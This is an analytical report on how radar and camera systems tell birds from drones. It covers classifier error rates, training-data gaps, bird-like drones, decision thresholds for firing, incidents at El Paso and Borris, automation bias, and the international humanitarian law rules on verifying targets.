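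A small drone can cause this problem even at fairly short range. White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023), in *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms*, apparently used the same Birmingham recordings as Atkinson and colleagues, but reported results for large and small drones separately. Their network recognised 94% of the pictures of two large drones, but only 73% of the pictures of the DJI Mini 2, whose rotors the radar could not detect. The Mini accounted for 29% of the drone pictures and about two-thirds of those the network missed. With a larger collection, White (2024), in *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance*, reached more than 98% for drones with a rotor signal and about 90% for those without.

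### Drone types missing from the training data

A classifier with only two outputs, "drone" and "bird", must assign one of them even to an aircraft unlike anything in its training data. Luo and colleagues tested this with the simulated echoes from their AirGuard study. They trained one version of the network on two quadcopters (the DJI Mavic 3 and Mini 2), a crow and an eagle. They trained the second on the Mavic 3, a six-rotor drone, an eight-rotor Ehang aircraft, a crow, an eagle and a kingfisher. The table gives the share of echoes that each version classified as a drone.

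| Simulated target | Trained on 2 drones, 2 birds | Trained on 3 drones, 3 birds |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Avata, four rotors | 99.6% | 88.4% |
| DJI Inspire 2, four rotors | 91.2% | 99.0% |
| Six-rotor drone | 66.8% | 99.2% (in training) |
| Ehang, eight rotors | 4.5% | 99.7% (in training) |
| Kingfisher | 11.8% | 1.2% (in training) |
| Parrot | 11.8% | 2.2% |
| Seagull | 10.6% | 6.2% |
| Owl | 2.1% | 6.1% |

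The first version of the classifier misclassified the Ehang, by far the largest aircraft in the set, as a bird more than 95% of the time. Adding the Ehang to the training data fixed this, but the second version missed 12% of the Avata's echoes, up from less than 1%, possibly because its training data no longer included the Mini 2. Luo and colleagues conclude that the training data must cover most types of drones and birds, which is hard when manufacturers keep releasing new drones.

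An alternative is to let the classifier answer "unknown". Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, tried this with simulated echoes of mobile phone signals. They trained a network on two quadcopters, a fixed-wing drone and a bird, then tested whether it could flag a racing drone and a six-rotor drone as unknown. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random unknown drone as less familiar than a random known target, so guessing scores 0.5. Their own method scored 0.557. In a second set of trials, with one to three unknown types, scores ranged from 0.245 to 0.630. At 0.245, the system usually rated the unknown drone as more familiar than the known targets.

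Kulhandjian and Aslanyan put more weight on the network's ability to separate the two unknown drones from each other. Their method generates extra training pictures from physical properties such as the number of rotors and the length of the blades. With these pictures, the network scored 0.965 at grouping the two drones separately, where 1 is perfect. But it scored 0.970 without them, so the method did not create this ability. Grouping the unknown drones is also of little use to an operator whose system can't first pick them out from everything else.

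Classifiers of radio signals have a similar weakness. According to *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), they are typically designed as if the training data included every drone type, but a firmware update can be enough to create a new one. Retraining the network on new types can make it worse at recognizing old ones.

The performance of camera-based detectors varies widely between collections of video. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of anti-drone methods, lists a detector with an average precision of 0.970 on one collection, 0.678 on a second and 0.498 on the Drone-vs-Bird videos. Some collections may be harder than others, but a buyer who saw only the first figure would expect far too much of the detector at a site that resembled the Drone-vs-Bird videos.

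### Too few identified birds

The AirGuard results show that the choice of birds matters as much as the choice of drones. The network whose only training birds were crows and eagles misclassified 12% of the kingfisher and parrot echoes as drones, but only 2% of the pigeon echoes. If real birds differ in the same way, a system's false positive rate will depend on which species live near the radar. The rate may also change in spring and autumn as migrating birds pass through, so a network trained and tested in winter could do worse in April.

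Researchers usually can't check this, because they rarely know which species they have recorded. Dale and colleagues did not know the species in their data. White and colleagues, who also relied mostly on unidentified birds, kept only the radar tracks whose height and duration were plausible for a bird. This is a sensible way to collect thousands of pictures with little effort, but it may remove the birds that are hardest to classify, such as those with odd tracks.

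### Gliding birds and fixed-wing drones

A gliding bird and a fixed-wing drone both keep their wings still and can fly smoothly for long periods, so they have more in common than a flapping bird and a quadcopter. A classifier that uses rotor lines should still reject a gliding gull, because the gull produces none, but it may miss a fixed-wing drone whose propeller is hard to detect. A classifier that relies on wingbeats or the shape of the flight path is more likely to mistake the gull for a drone. Ahmad and colleagues name large gliding birds as a possible source of false alarms, and suggest using ornithologists' observations to adjust the system when such birds are present.

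Fixed-wing drones have some rotor signal. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan modelled one with two 15 cm blades turning 70 to 120 times a second, comparable to a quadcopter's rotor. But the fixed-wing drone has one propeller instead of four, and the frequency shift from a forward-facing propeller changes with the direction of flight.

Dale's network distinguished fixed-wing from rotary-wing drones with an F1 score of 0.97, using a radar with a much shorter wavelength than Gamekeeper's. The two types evidently look quite different on such a radar, so a network trained only on quadcopters may have learned little that helps it recognise a fixed-wing drone. However, this experiment compared drones only with each other, not with birds. Ahmad and colleagues flew a fixed-wing model in their trials but averaged the results over all the drones, so they do not report how often the classifier mistook it for a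 bird.

### Flocks and swarms

The Birmingham radars can't separate two objects at the same angle if their distances differ by less than about 80 metres, so a small flock often forms a single track. Each bird then adds its own line to the spectrogram, and White and colleagues warn that together these lines can resemble the rotor signal of a large drone.

The spacing of the lines should help to tell a flock of birds from a drone. These radars can separate frequencies about 4 Hz apart, equivalent to a speed difference of half a metre per second, so birds in a flock easily produce several lines close together. A two-bladed rotor turning 90 times a second produces lines 180 Hz apart. Two birds' speeds towards the radar would have to differ by about 20 metres per second to produce the same spacing. But a distant drone may show only one or two faint lines, and a network trained to recognise a stack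 of lines may not use the spacing between them.

A swarm of drones with undetectable rotors could look like a flock of birds. Ahmad and colleagues are more worried about the number of drones. They cite a record of 3,281 drones in the air at once, and warn that a much smaller swarm could overwhelm a radar that is already tracking hundreds of birds and cars. They also suggest raising the threshold for large flocks, which would reduce false alarms but could also suppress a swarm that the software had mistaken for a flock. They report no measurements of how often that would happen.

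### Training on simulated drones

Simulation could fill some of the gaps in the training data, and White and colleagues tested how well simulated drones can replace real ones. They simulated the two large drones, the DJI Inspire 2 and Matrice 300, and kept real pictures of birds and the Mini.

White and colleagues first flew the drones and recorded their paths and motor speeds 20 or 30 times a second. Their simulation treats each blade as a thin wire and adds up the echoes from every point along it. Unadjusted, it produced up to ten pairs of rotor lines of almost equal strength, whereas the real drones typically showed three to five pairs at short range, each 3 to 8 decibels weaker than the one before. They therefore weakened the simulated outer lines until they roughly matched the real ones. Finally, they added the simulated echo to real background noise, extracted along the same route when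 their drones were not there.

They made four versions that differed in how the motors behaved, trained a network on each, and tested all the networks on the same real recordings. The last three columns give the share of pictures each network classified correctly.

| Large drones in the training data | Accuracy | Large drones | Mini | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 89.7% | 94.0% | 73.3% | 90.5% |
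| Simulated, recorded motor speeds, smoothed | 86.6% | 85.4% | 67.3% | 93.0% |
| Simulated, one recorded speed per radar update | 85.9% | 83.0% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Simulated, one motor only | 86.1% | 84.2% | 66.6% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, same constant speed for all motors | 84.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% | 94.5% |

With the best simulation, accuracy fell by only three percentage points, but the network missed about 15% of the large-drone pictures instead of 6%. Accuracy held up partly because the network recognised more of the birds. Simulated training had made it more inclined to answer "bird" in general, so it also recognised fewer pictures of the Mini, although the training pictures of that drone had not changed.

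Training on simulations with constant motor speeds gave the worst result. Real motors speed up and slow down with wind and manoeuvres, so the rotor lines wander and split, and a network trained only on straight, clean lines recognises fewer real drones. Even the best simulation kept the lines visible at every distance, while real ones came and went at long range, which may explain some of the remaining misses.

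White and colleagues replaced recordings of real flights with simulated copies of the same flights, so their experiment doesn't show whether simulation would help a network recognise a drone that nobody has recorded, which would be simulation's greatest benefit. They expected a mixture of real and simulated data to do better than the limited real data alone, but did not test this. It is slightly encouraging that one of the three classifiers Ahmad and colleagues compared on a single real quadcopter had been trained entirely on synthetic data.

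### Drones built to look like birds

Some drones resemble birds by design. In March 2026 a Dutch company showed a gull-shaped fixed-wing drone at a defence exhibition in Brussels. It looks and flies almost like a real gull, according to 廖 and 唐 (2026), in *如何让“仿生鸟”现形* ("How to expose 'bionic birds'"), an article in the Chinese military newspaper *PLA Daily*. They also describe flapping-wing drones that make 39 decibels of noise or less, far quieter than ordinary rotors. They don't give any detection rates or the distance at which the noise was measured. The article is good evidence that such designs exist and that armed forces are thinking about them, but it doesn't show how often radar misclassifies these drones.

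Like distance, imitation can mislead several sensors at once. A drone that flies by flapping produces no rotor lines on radar and has visible wings on camera, so when both sensors indicate a bird, the evidence is much weaker than usual.

廖 and 唐 suggest telling imitation birds from real ones by the steady sound of an electric motor. They also report that a Chinese research team has done so using polarisation, the direction in which reflected light waves vibrate, which depends on the reflecting material. They give no error rates for either method.

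Many radars filter out small, slow objects before classification to reduce false alarms. This also removes small, slow drones, and a better classifier can't recover them because it never receives their tracks.

An ordinary test might barely show the loss. If one test drone in 50 behaves like a bird, and the system would otherwise recognise 90% of all drones, the filter lowers recall only to about 88%. An airport that mostly worries about hobbyists could reasonably accept that for 80% fewer false alarms, but a military base whose opponent has bird-like drones could not, because the opponent may send the drones the filter discards. Ahmad and colleagues see a similar risk in adjusting a classifier for migration seasons or local bird habits, since the assumptions may be wrong and adversaries can exploit them. Operators can keep the slow tracks and check them with another sensor, but they have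 to pay for the extra checks.

### Ruse or perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an adversary to trust that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that trust. The article's examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. It expressly permits ruses of war, such as camouflage and decoys, which mislead the enemy without inviting trust in legal protection.

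A soldier might ignore a drone that looks like a gull because gulls are harmless and common. In that case the disguise works much like a camouflage net and is a ruse. It would come closer to perfidy if he held his fire because he believed the law required him to spare the bird. But the law does not protect an individual wild bird as it protects a medic or a surrendering soldier, so the disguise exploits little trust in legal protection. The better view is that the disguise alone is a permitted ruse.

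The law protects the natural environment in some respects, and a soldier beside a nature reserve might think he must not shoot the birds there. An attack by a bird-like drone would breach Article 37 only if the operator intended to exploit that belief and killed, injured or captured someone by doing so. A drone that only takes photographs would not meet the second condition.

A disguise that suggests a civilian machine is harder to defend. Suppose soldiers see that the gull is a robot but mistake it for a biologist's survey drone, as its operator planned in order to get close enough to kill them. The deception then relies on the legal protection of civilians and their property. The article's example of feigning civilian status fits people more naturally than objects, so whether it extends to a drone is still arguable.

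It is also unclear how Article 37 applies when the deception works only on software. The article refers to the confidence of an adversary, but if a radar discards the track before anyone sees it, no person has believed anything. One could reply that the software carries out its commanders' decisions about what to spare, so deceiving it amounts to deceiving them. The question matters little for bird-like drones, because commanders filter out birds to reduce false alarms, not because they think the law requires it.

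## From a "drone" label to a decision to fire

When a radar mislabels a gull as a drone, the gull is not harmed if the label only turns a camera towards it, but if somebody fires a gun because of the label, the shots may kill the gull and endanger people under the falling bullets. The table lists the consequences of the usual responses when the object is not a hostile drone.

| Response | Cost of an error | Can people undo it? |
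|---|---|---|
| Camera check | A few seconds of an operator's attention | Nothing to undo |
| Alert or airspace closure | Stopped flights, people taking shelter | They can lift it, but the lost time is gone |
| Jamming | Lost radio links nearby, perhaps a crashed hobby drone | Usually, by switching off the jammer |
| Radio takeover | A harmless drone forced to land | Usually, by giving it back |
| Net | A trapped bird | Only by freeing it in time |
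| Interceptor drone | A collision and falling debris | Only before contact |
| Laser | A burnt object, and a risk to whatever is behind it | Only before the beam does damage |
| Gun or missile | A destroyed object, falling bullets or debris | No |

Jamming and radio takeover do nothing to a bird or a balloon, because neither has a control link to break. Glen VanHerck, a retired general who led US Northern Command until 2024, wants radio techniques to be the foundation of drone defence. According to CBS News' *Why is the U.S. government exploring using high-energy lasers*, he says more than 80% of the drones encountered around the world are commercial models that such techniques can bring down. Radio techniques don't work on drones that fly a stored route or trail an optical fibre, so defenders still need physical weapons for those.

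A laser damages its target by heating it, and any part of the beam that misses keeps going. Altman (2026), in *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example*, quotes a test official at Northern Command who wondered in 2024 what the beam might do to passing aircraft, satellites or "hikers up on a hill". AVweb's *Senator Raises Safety Concerns Over Anti-Drone Laser System* reports that the US military and the FAA later ran tests to check, among other things, the beam's shutoff mechanism. In April 2026 they concluded that the laser poses no undue risk to passenger aircraft when proper safety controls are in place (FAA, 2026). That finding is about the risk to bystanders and doesn't measure how often the operators will aim at the wrong object.

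Ukrainian forces hang canopies of netting, some of it old fishing net, to tangle the propellers of Russian drones, including fibre-guided ones that nobody can jam. *This Anti-Drone Tech Has An Unintentional Impact On Local Wildlife* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that birds frequently fly into the nets too, and may break bones, strangle or starve unless somebody cuts them free. Nets can't distinguish birds from drones, and they have no threshold that an operator could raise when cranes are migrating, as a radar does.

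### The time budget

Every check before a shot uses up time, and the total is easy to work out:

time available = (distance at which tracking starts − closest distance at which stopping the drone still helps) ÷ speed

Suppose a radar starts tracking a drone 2 km away, and the defenders have to stop it at least 500 metres out. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers those 1,500 metres in 100 seconds, and one at 50 metres per second covers them in 30. In the table below, the classification delay is the average that Ahmad and colleagues measured, and the other times are invented.

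| Step | Time | Distance at 15 m/s | Distance at 50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar classifies the track as a drone | 9.15 s | 137 m | 458 m |
| Camera turns and focuses | 5 s | 75 m | 250 m |
| Operator looks and decides | 10 s | 150 m | 500 m |
| Weapon takes effect | 5 s | 75 m | 250 m |
| Total | 29.15 s | 437 m | 1,458 m |

The defenders have 71 seconds to spare against the slower drone, enough for the operator to look several more times or ask a colleague, but less than a second against the faster one. If the radar loses the track once and needs another 9.15 seconds to classify the new track, the faster drone will be about 85 metres away when the weapon takes effect.

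Requiring repeated classifications also has a drawback, because it takes time. If the system waits for ten drone classifications in a row instead of one, it needs at least nine more updates. On a radar like Gamekeeper that takes 2.4 seconds, in which the faster drone covers another 122 metres.

The defenders could save time by pointing the camera at objects before the radar has classified them. But the radar may be following several hundred objects at once, and a single camera that spent five seconds on each of 300 would take 25 minutes. Detecting the drone at 3 km instead of 2 km would add 20 seconds against the faster drone, but the radar would have to be about five times as sensitive, and the rotor signal would be weaker at that distance.

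Sending a fighter to look takes far longer than any of this. The Vilnius alert lasted 38 minutes from the first warning to the all-clear, and a drone flying at 50 metres per second would cover 114 km in that time.

### How pressure moves the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the object is a hostile drone, *M* the cost of letting such a drone through, and *W* the cost of firing at the wrong object. If the operator has to decide now and cares only about the expected cost, firing is the better choice when:

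*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which is the same as:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a missed drone is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot, it falls to 0.1. If a wrongful shot might hit an airliner and is 99 times as bad as a missed drone, it rises to 0.99. The experimental classifier raised about 82 false alarms for each real drone, so *p* is about 1.2% when it declares a drone. Firing on the radar's label alone would then make sense only if a missed drone were more than 83 times as bad as a wrongful shot. The formula describes how the harm of each error affects the decision to fire, but the law may forbid a shot that meets the threshold.

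A recent attack raises *M* in the minds of the people on duty, even if the sensors perform the same as before. Lack of time instead limits the operator's options. An operator with a minute to spare can look again, which is usually better than either firing or letting the drone through. The faster drone in the table doesn't leave time for that.

One sensible response is to set a low threshold for turning the camera, where a mistake does little harm, and a much higher one for firing the weapon. Another is to require a particular kind of evidence. Lithuania's peacetime rules require somebody to identify a target visually before the armed forces destroy it, according to Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian fighter nearly fired on ultralight, army chief says* (2026). The army chief, Raimundas Vaikšnoras, said that a camera or a fighter pilot has to tell a threat from birds, or from a person in a balloon,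 an ultralight aircraft or a paraglider. He also disclosed that a fighter had nearly fired on an ultralight in the spring, a mistake that would probably have killed whoever was on board.

The rule can't guarantee a successful shot even when the identification is right. Daily Baltic also reports that on the night of 11 November 2026, a drone entered Lithuania from Belarus, and NATO fighters identified it but could not shoot it down.

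### Which steps the machine performs

Weapons that can carry out the whole sequence by themselves are older than small drones. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun carried on US Navy ships since 1980, can search for a target, detect it, determine whether it is a threat, track it, fire, and assess the result. The crew decides when to put the gun in automatic mode. It was built mainly to stop anti-ship missiles in their last seconds of flight, and it identifies threats largely by how they move. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 2.7 km, a distance beyond the gun's effective range, in 9 seconds, which leaves no time for the kind of classification that drone radars attempt.

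Judging by movement works reasonably well at sea, where few harmless objects fly towards a ship at that speed. But during an exercise in the Pacific in June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* locked on to an American A-6 instead of the practice target it was towing, and shot the aircraft down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range, so the accident depended on human error as well as the gun's targeting error.

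Many newer weapons against small drones divide the work between person and machine differently. With SMASH, a computerised rifle sight made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, the soldier picks the target and holds the trigger, and the sight releases the shot when it calculates that the bullet will hit. Anvil, an interceptor drone made by the American company Anduril, flies to its target by itself and sends video so an operator can identify the target before Anvil rams it. With some Ukrainian interceptors, a pilot flies most of the way and software takes over for the final approach.

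"Automatic target recognition" is a loose description of that last step. Software that locks on to a patch of pixels and steers towards it doesn't need to identify what the patch shows, so if the pilot selected a stork, it would follow the stork just as it would a drone. Other software does classify the objects in the image, and can make all the errors described earlier. A buyer would need to ask which kind a product uses, because both can fly the last few hundred metres without a pilot.

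Interceptors also have to withstand the weather. Vaikšnoras said that systems Ukraine brought to Lithuania in the spring of 2026 could not handle the local conditions, and Ukraine took them back for further development. He mentioned low clouds and icing as problems for imported equipment. Low cloud can also hide the target from the camera meant to check it.

The LOCUST, a laser weapon made by the American company AeroVironment, detects an object and keeps a beam on it until the heat disables it. CBS News described this process without specifying who or what decides that the object is a drone, a question that became important in Texas in February 2026.

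### The balloon near El Paso

Near El Paso, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) personnel fired a LOCUST borrowed from the Army at what they took to be a Mexican cartel's drone. An unnamed official later said the object appeared to have been a mylar party balloon, according to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). Altman describes the incident as the first publicly known case of a laser shooting down an object over the United States outside a test.

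The accounts differ in almost every detail:

| Report | What the laser hit | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public, from NPR | Apparently one party balloon | CBP |
| CBS News | At least one party balloon | CBP |
| Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion* | One party balloon | The US military |
| KRDO, from CNN | Four mylar balloons | CBP, with defence personnel present, though one source said the military |
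| Michigan Public's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), from the Associated Press | Nothing | CBP |

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy publicly attributed the episode to an incursion by a cartel drone. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, said this was not what Congress had been told. After a classified briefing in March, Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that the uses of the laser did not appear to have dealt with any specific drone threat. A balloon is the best-supported explanation because several news organisations reported it from their own sources, but all the sources were anonymous and some may have been the same people.

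Even less is known about the evidence CBP had when it fired. None of these reports specifies which sensor found the object, whether a classifier had scored it, or whether anyone looked at it through a camera. A party balloon has no rotors and drifts with the wind, so in principle both its echo and its movement should have raised doubts that it was a drone. But the metal coating on a mylar balloon reflects radar well, and at long range a missing rotor signal is only weak evidence that an object isn't a drone.

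It was reasonable to expect a drone. Officials told Congress they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. That many drones makes a "drone" label there more likely to be correct, but it may also make people less likely to question it.

The FAA had not finished assessing whether the laser was safe for other aircraft. It closed the airspace around El Paso for what was meant to be ten days, but reopened it within hours. Medical evacuation flights still had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, whereas failing to shoot down the balloon would have done no harm.

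### A correct label and the wrong target

About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, roughly 50 miles southeast of El Paso, used a LOCUST to shoot down a small CBP drone. US officials confirmed this to Altman and Newdick (*Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, 2026). The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said in a joint statement that the "seemingly threatening" aircraft had been flying in military airspace.

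This time the object was a drone, so even a perfect classifier would have given the soldiers the same label, and more training data would not have helped. CBP had launched the drone without notifying the military task force at the border, according to DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas after briefing* (2026), so the soldiers didn't know it was CBP's. A phone call or a shared list of flights might have prevented the shot.

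In the formula for firing, *p* is therefore the product of two probabilities. If the operators are 95% sure that an object is a drone, and one drone in five in that area is hostile, *p* is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. A classifier that made them completely certain would raise *p* only to 20%.

The military has used the laser more since then. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) reports that it shot down three drones on 25 and 26 August 2026 and 11 in total in less than two weeks. Military officials said they now coordinate regularly with the FAA. The figures come from those officials, so they are evidence that the laser can bring down drones but a poor basis for estimating how often its operators choose the wrong target.

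### Forty-three shots at Borris

On the evening of 28 September 2025, soldiers at the Borris shooting range in Denmark fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. Unexplained drone activity over Danish and Norwegian installations had made people nervous. The Danish broadcaster TV2 later found evidence that the soldiers may have fired at a passenger plane, as sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reports, but the military denies it.

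The dispute is mostly about the time of the shots:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.06 to 8.07 pm | A Widerøe Dash 8-400 passes over the range at 2,800 metres, according to flight data |
| 8.09 pm | A resident writes in a message that soldiers have just shot at a plane |
| 8.15 pm | Another witness calls the police about gunfire and a suspected drone |
| 8.20 pm | The soldiers fire, according to the Defence Command |

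The message and the call both came before the official time of the shooting. They are fairly strong evidence that somebody fired earlier than the military says, but they don't prove what the soldiers were aiming at. In July 2026 the police were still investigating, and the defence minister had asked the Defence Command to review the new information.

An aeroplane's lights can look like a drone's at night. The Dash 8-400 has a wingspan of about 28 metres, so from 2,800 metres away, lights on its wingtips look as far apart as lights one metre apart seen from 100 metres. An observer has to be able to judge the distance to judge the size. The plane was probably too high for rifle fire to endanger it much, but aviation experts warned that a bullet fired upwards can travel up to five miles and kill someone when it comes down.

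There seems to be no well-documented public case of a weapon firing at a bird that its operators had mistaken for a drone, but such cases could go unrecorded. CBP would ask what happened to a downed drone, and a passenger plane has a flight record, but nobody is likely to report a missing gull, and soldiers in a war have little reason to investigate one.

### Alarm fatigue and automation bias

A person who checks the machine's label can give it too little weight or too much. Frequent false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which people ignore alarms or respond more slowly, even to real ones. Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, leads people to approve a wrong label or overlook something the machine has missed.

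Ahmad and colleagues warn that false alarms can be extremely distracting for radar operators and affect their confidence in the classifications. This could plausibly lead to alarm fatigue, but they did not measure how operators responded. Better evidence comes from a 1990s experiment by psychologists James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton. Students worked on a demanding task while responding to alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. Most students' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were true. If radar operators did the same with a classifier whose precision was 1.2%, they would respond to about one alarm in 80 and would almost certainly miss the day's one real drone.

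In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated automation bias with a simulated flight task. Some students had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than those without it. They also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted the instruments, which they had been told were completely reliable. The size of the effect may well be different for soldiers under attack in a control room.

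A case from the Iraq war suggests that trained crews are also prone to automation bias. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Automation bias is only part of the explanation, because other things went wrong too, including a fault in the equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly.

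Both failures can make a human check much weaker than it looks on paper. Suppose an operator who studies the camera picture recognises 90% of drones and mistakes 10% of birds for drones. If the operator approves half the labels without looking, the share of wrongly labelled birds that get through is:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 55%

If the operator instead dismisses half the labels without looking, the share of correctly labelled drones that the check confirms is:

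0.5 × 0.90 = 45%

The same classifier could produce either result at different sites. An operator will be right nearly all the time by dismissing every alarm at a quiet airport, or by approving every alarm at a base under daily attack. Occasional test alarms with known answers could reveal which habit an operator has formed. The system could also show the camera picture first and the radar's label only after the operator has made a judgement. That takes a few more seconds, which the defenders in the earlier example have only against the slower drone.

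## What the law of distinction requires of a target check

An operator who never mistakes a bird for a drone may still shoot at something the law protects. Under international humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, people are either combatants or civilians, and objects are either military objectives or civilian objects. Drones and birds have no separate category. These rules did not govern the shots at Borris, because there was no armed conflict in Denmark, but they would apply if the same soldiers were defending the range against an invader.

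### The treaty rules

The main rules are in five articles of Additional Protocol I:

| Article | The rule in plain words |
|---|---|
| 48 | Armed forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. |
| 50 | A civilian is a person who does not belong to the armed forces. In case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. |
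| 51 | Nobody may attack civilians, except those taking a direct part in hostilities, and only while they do so. Nobody may launch an attack that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction, or one likely to cause excessive civilian harm. |
| 52 | Attackers may target an object only if it is a military objective. In case of doubt about how somebody is using a normally civilian object, it counts as civilian. |
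| 57 | Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. |

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2026 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives examples. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and their status rarely changes. A hotel can become one by use while troops are staying in it, and a requisitioned civilian vehicle can be one only while it carries soldiers to the front.

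A drone can be either a military objective or a civilian object. An attack drone with a built-in warhead is a military objective by nature. A camera quadcopter from a shop is a civilian object, like a private car, and attackers must spare it. If a soldier borrows a surveyor's quadcopter to direct artillery, it becomes a military objective by use, and it becomes a civilian object again once the surveyor has it back. Its rotors, outline and radio signal are the same throughout, so a classifier that relies on them can't detect the change.

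The presumption in Article 52 may help the surveyor, but Roscini (2017), in *Animals and the law of armed conflict*, notes that it covers only doubt about an object's use and may not bind states that have not joined the treaty. A commander could also argue that quadcopters are no longer "normally" civilian near a front line, where soldiers fly most of them.

The legal line therefore cuts across the line between living things and machines:

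| | Lawful to attack | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Living | A soldier who is fighting, a pigeon carrying military messages | A farmer, a soldier too badly wounded to fight, a wild gull |
| Machine | An enemy army's reconnaissance drone | A surveyor's drone, an ambulance |

A perfect bird-drone classifier would separate the rows of this table, but soldiers have to separate the columns.

### Where a bird stands

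The treaty's rules on distinction do not mention animals, so the gull's place in the table needs explaining. A gull can't be a civilian, because Article 50 defines civilians as persons. Roscini considers whether some animals could be combatants. A bill in the US Congress would have reclassified military working dogs as "canine members of the armed forces", but it did not pass in that form, and American law still treats the dogs as equipment. De Hemptinne (2017), in *The Protection of Animals During Warfare*, points out that combatants also have duties that animals can't carry out, such as telling people who are fighting from people who are not.

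Roscini concludes that animals are best treated as objects, although "object" ordinarily means something inanimate. Article 54 of the same treaty includes livestock among the objects that civilians need to survive, and the French and Spanish texts of Article 52 use *biens* and *bienes*, words for goods or property that can include living things. This wording supports treating a farmer's geese as objects more strongly than it does a wild gull, which belongs to nobody.

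The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein appears to treat animals as neither persons nor objects. Roscini's better argument for classing them as objects is that, on Dinstein's view, neither the test for combatants nor the test for military objectives would apply, so there would be no rule for deciding when soldiers may attack an animal. If animals are objects, the test for military objectives applies. Cavalry horses and messenger pigeons are then military objectives because of their use, and other animals, including wild and stray ones, are civilian objects.

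De Hemptinne reaches the same result. Peters, de Hemptinne and Kolb (2022), in *Animals in Wartime*, are less comfortable with it because rules written for inanimate things don't account for an animal's capacity to feel pain. Their objection is reasonable, but it concerns how much protection animals should have. Nobody in this debate argues that a wild gull is a lawful target in its own right.

Birds are also part of the natural environment. Article 35, as printed in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, prohibits methods of warfare expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to it. Peters and colleagues stress that the damage must meet all three conditions, so a gun that shot a few gulls by mistake would fall far short of the limit. Harm to birds can still count when commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of an attack against its military advantage, but how much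 it should count is unsettled. Roscini describes views ranging from valuing animals only because they are useful to people to valuing them for their own sake. De Hemptinne thinks attackers should take all measures to avoid collateral harm to endangered species, and should consider the welfare of other animals when harm to them is foreseeable.

A bird is not a military objective unless an army is using it, so a correct "bird" label almost always means that soldiers have no lawful reason to attack. Correctly identifying a drone doesn't establish whether they may attack it, because it may belong to an army, a farmer or a television crew.

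### The four parts of verifying a target

Article 57 does not explain how to verify a target. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the task into four parts. The table applies them to soldiers guarding an ammunition depot in wartime whose radar picks up a small object two kilometres away.

| Part | What it involves | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Finding out about the object and the situation around it | Radar echo, camera picture, radio signals, reports of who is flying nearby |
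| Assessing reliability | Judging how far to trust the information | The classifier's errors at this distance and in this weather, the chance of deception |
| Legal characterisation | Applying the legal test to the facts | Whether the object is a military objective |
| Confirming the individual target | Making sure that the weapon will hit the object that was checked | Whether the radar, the camera and the gun all point at the same object |

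Bird-drone classification is mainly part of gathering information. Its output is a fact, or at least a probable one, about whether an object in the air is a bird or a drone. The tests described in earlier sections are part of assessing how reliable that information is. A soldier who knows that the classifier recognises large quadcopters well but often misses small ones can better judge its label than one who knows only its overall accuracy.

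Sari reports that, for reliability, Denmark's military manual requires several types of information, preferably independent of one another. A radar track and a camera picture would normally qualify, although distance can make both less reliable at once. Under an expert manual on air and missile warfare, attackers should also consider possible enemy disinformation, which here would include drones built to look like birds.

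Identifying an object as a drone is only the first step in determining its legal status. The soldiers also need to know whose drone it is and what it is doing. They might learn this from its direction of approach, its behaviour, or a list of their own side's flights. Near Fort Hancock, the missing fact was that the drone belonged to the border agency. A friendly army's drone is not a civilian object, so shooting it down would be a different kind of mistake from shooting down a surveyor's, but the same information would help prevent both.

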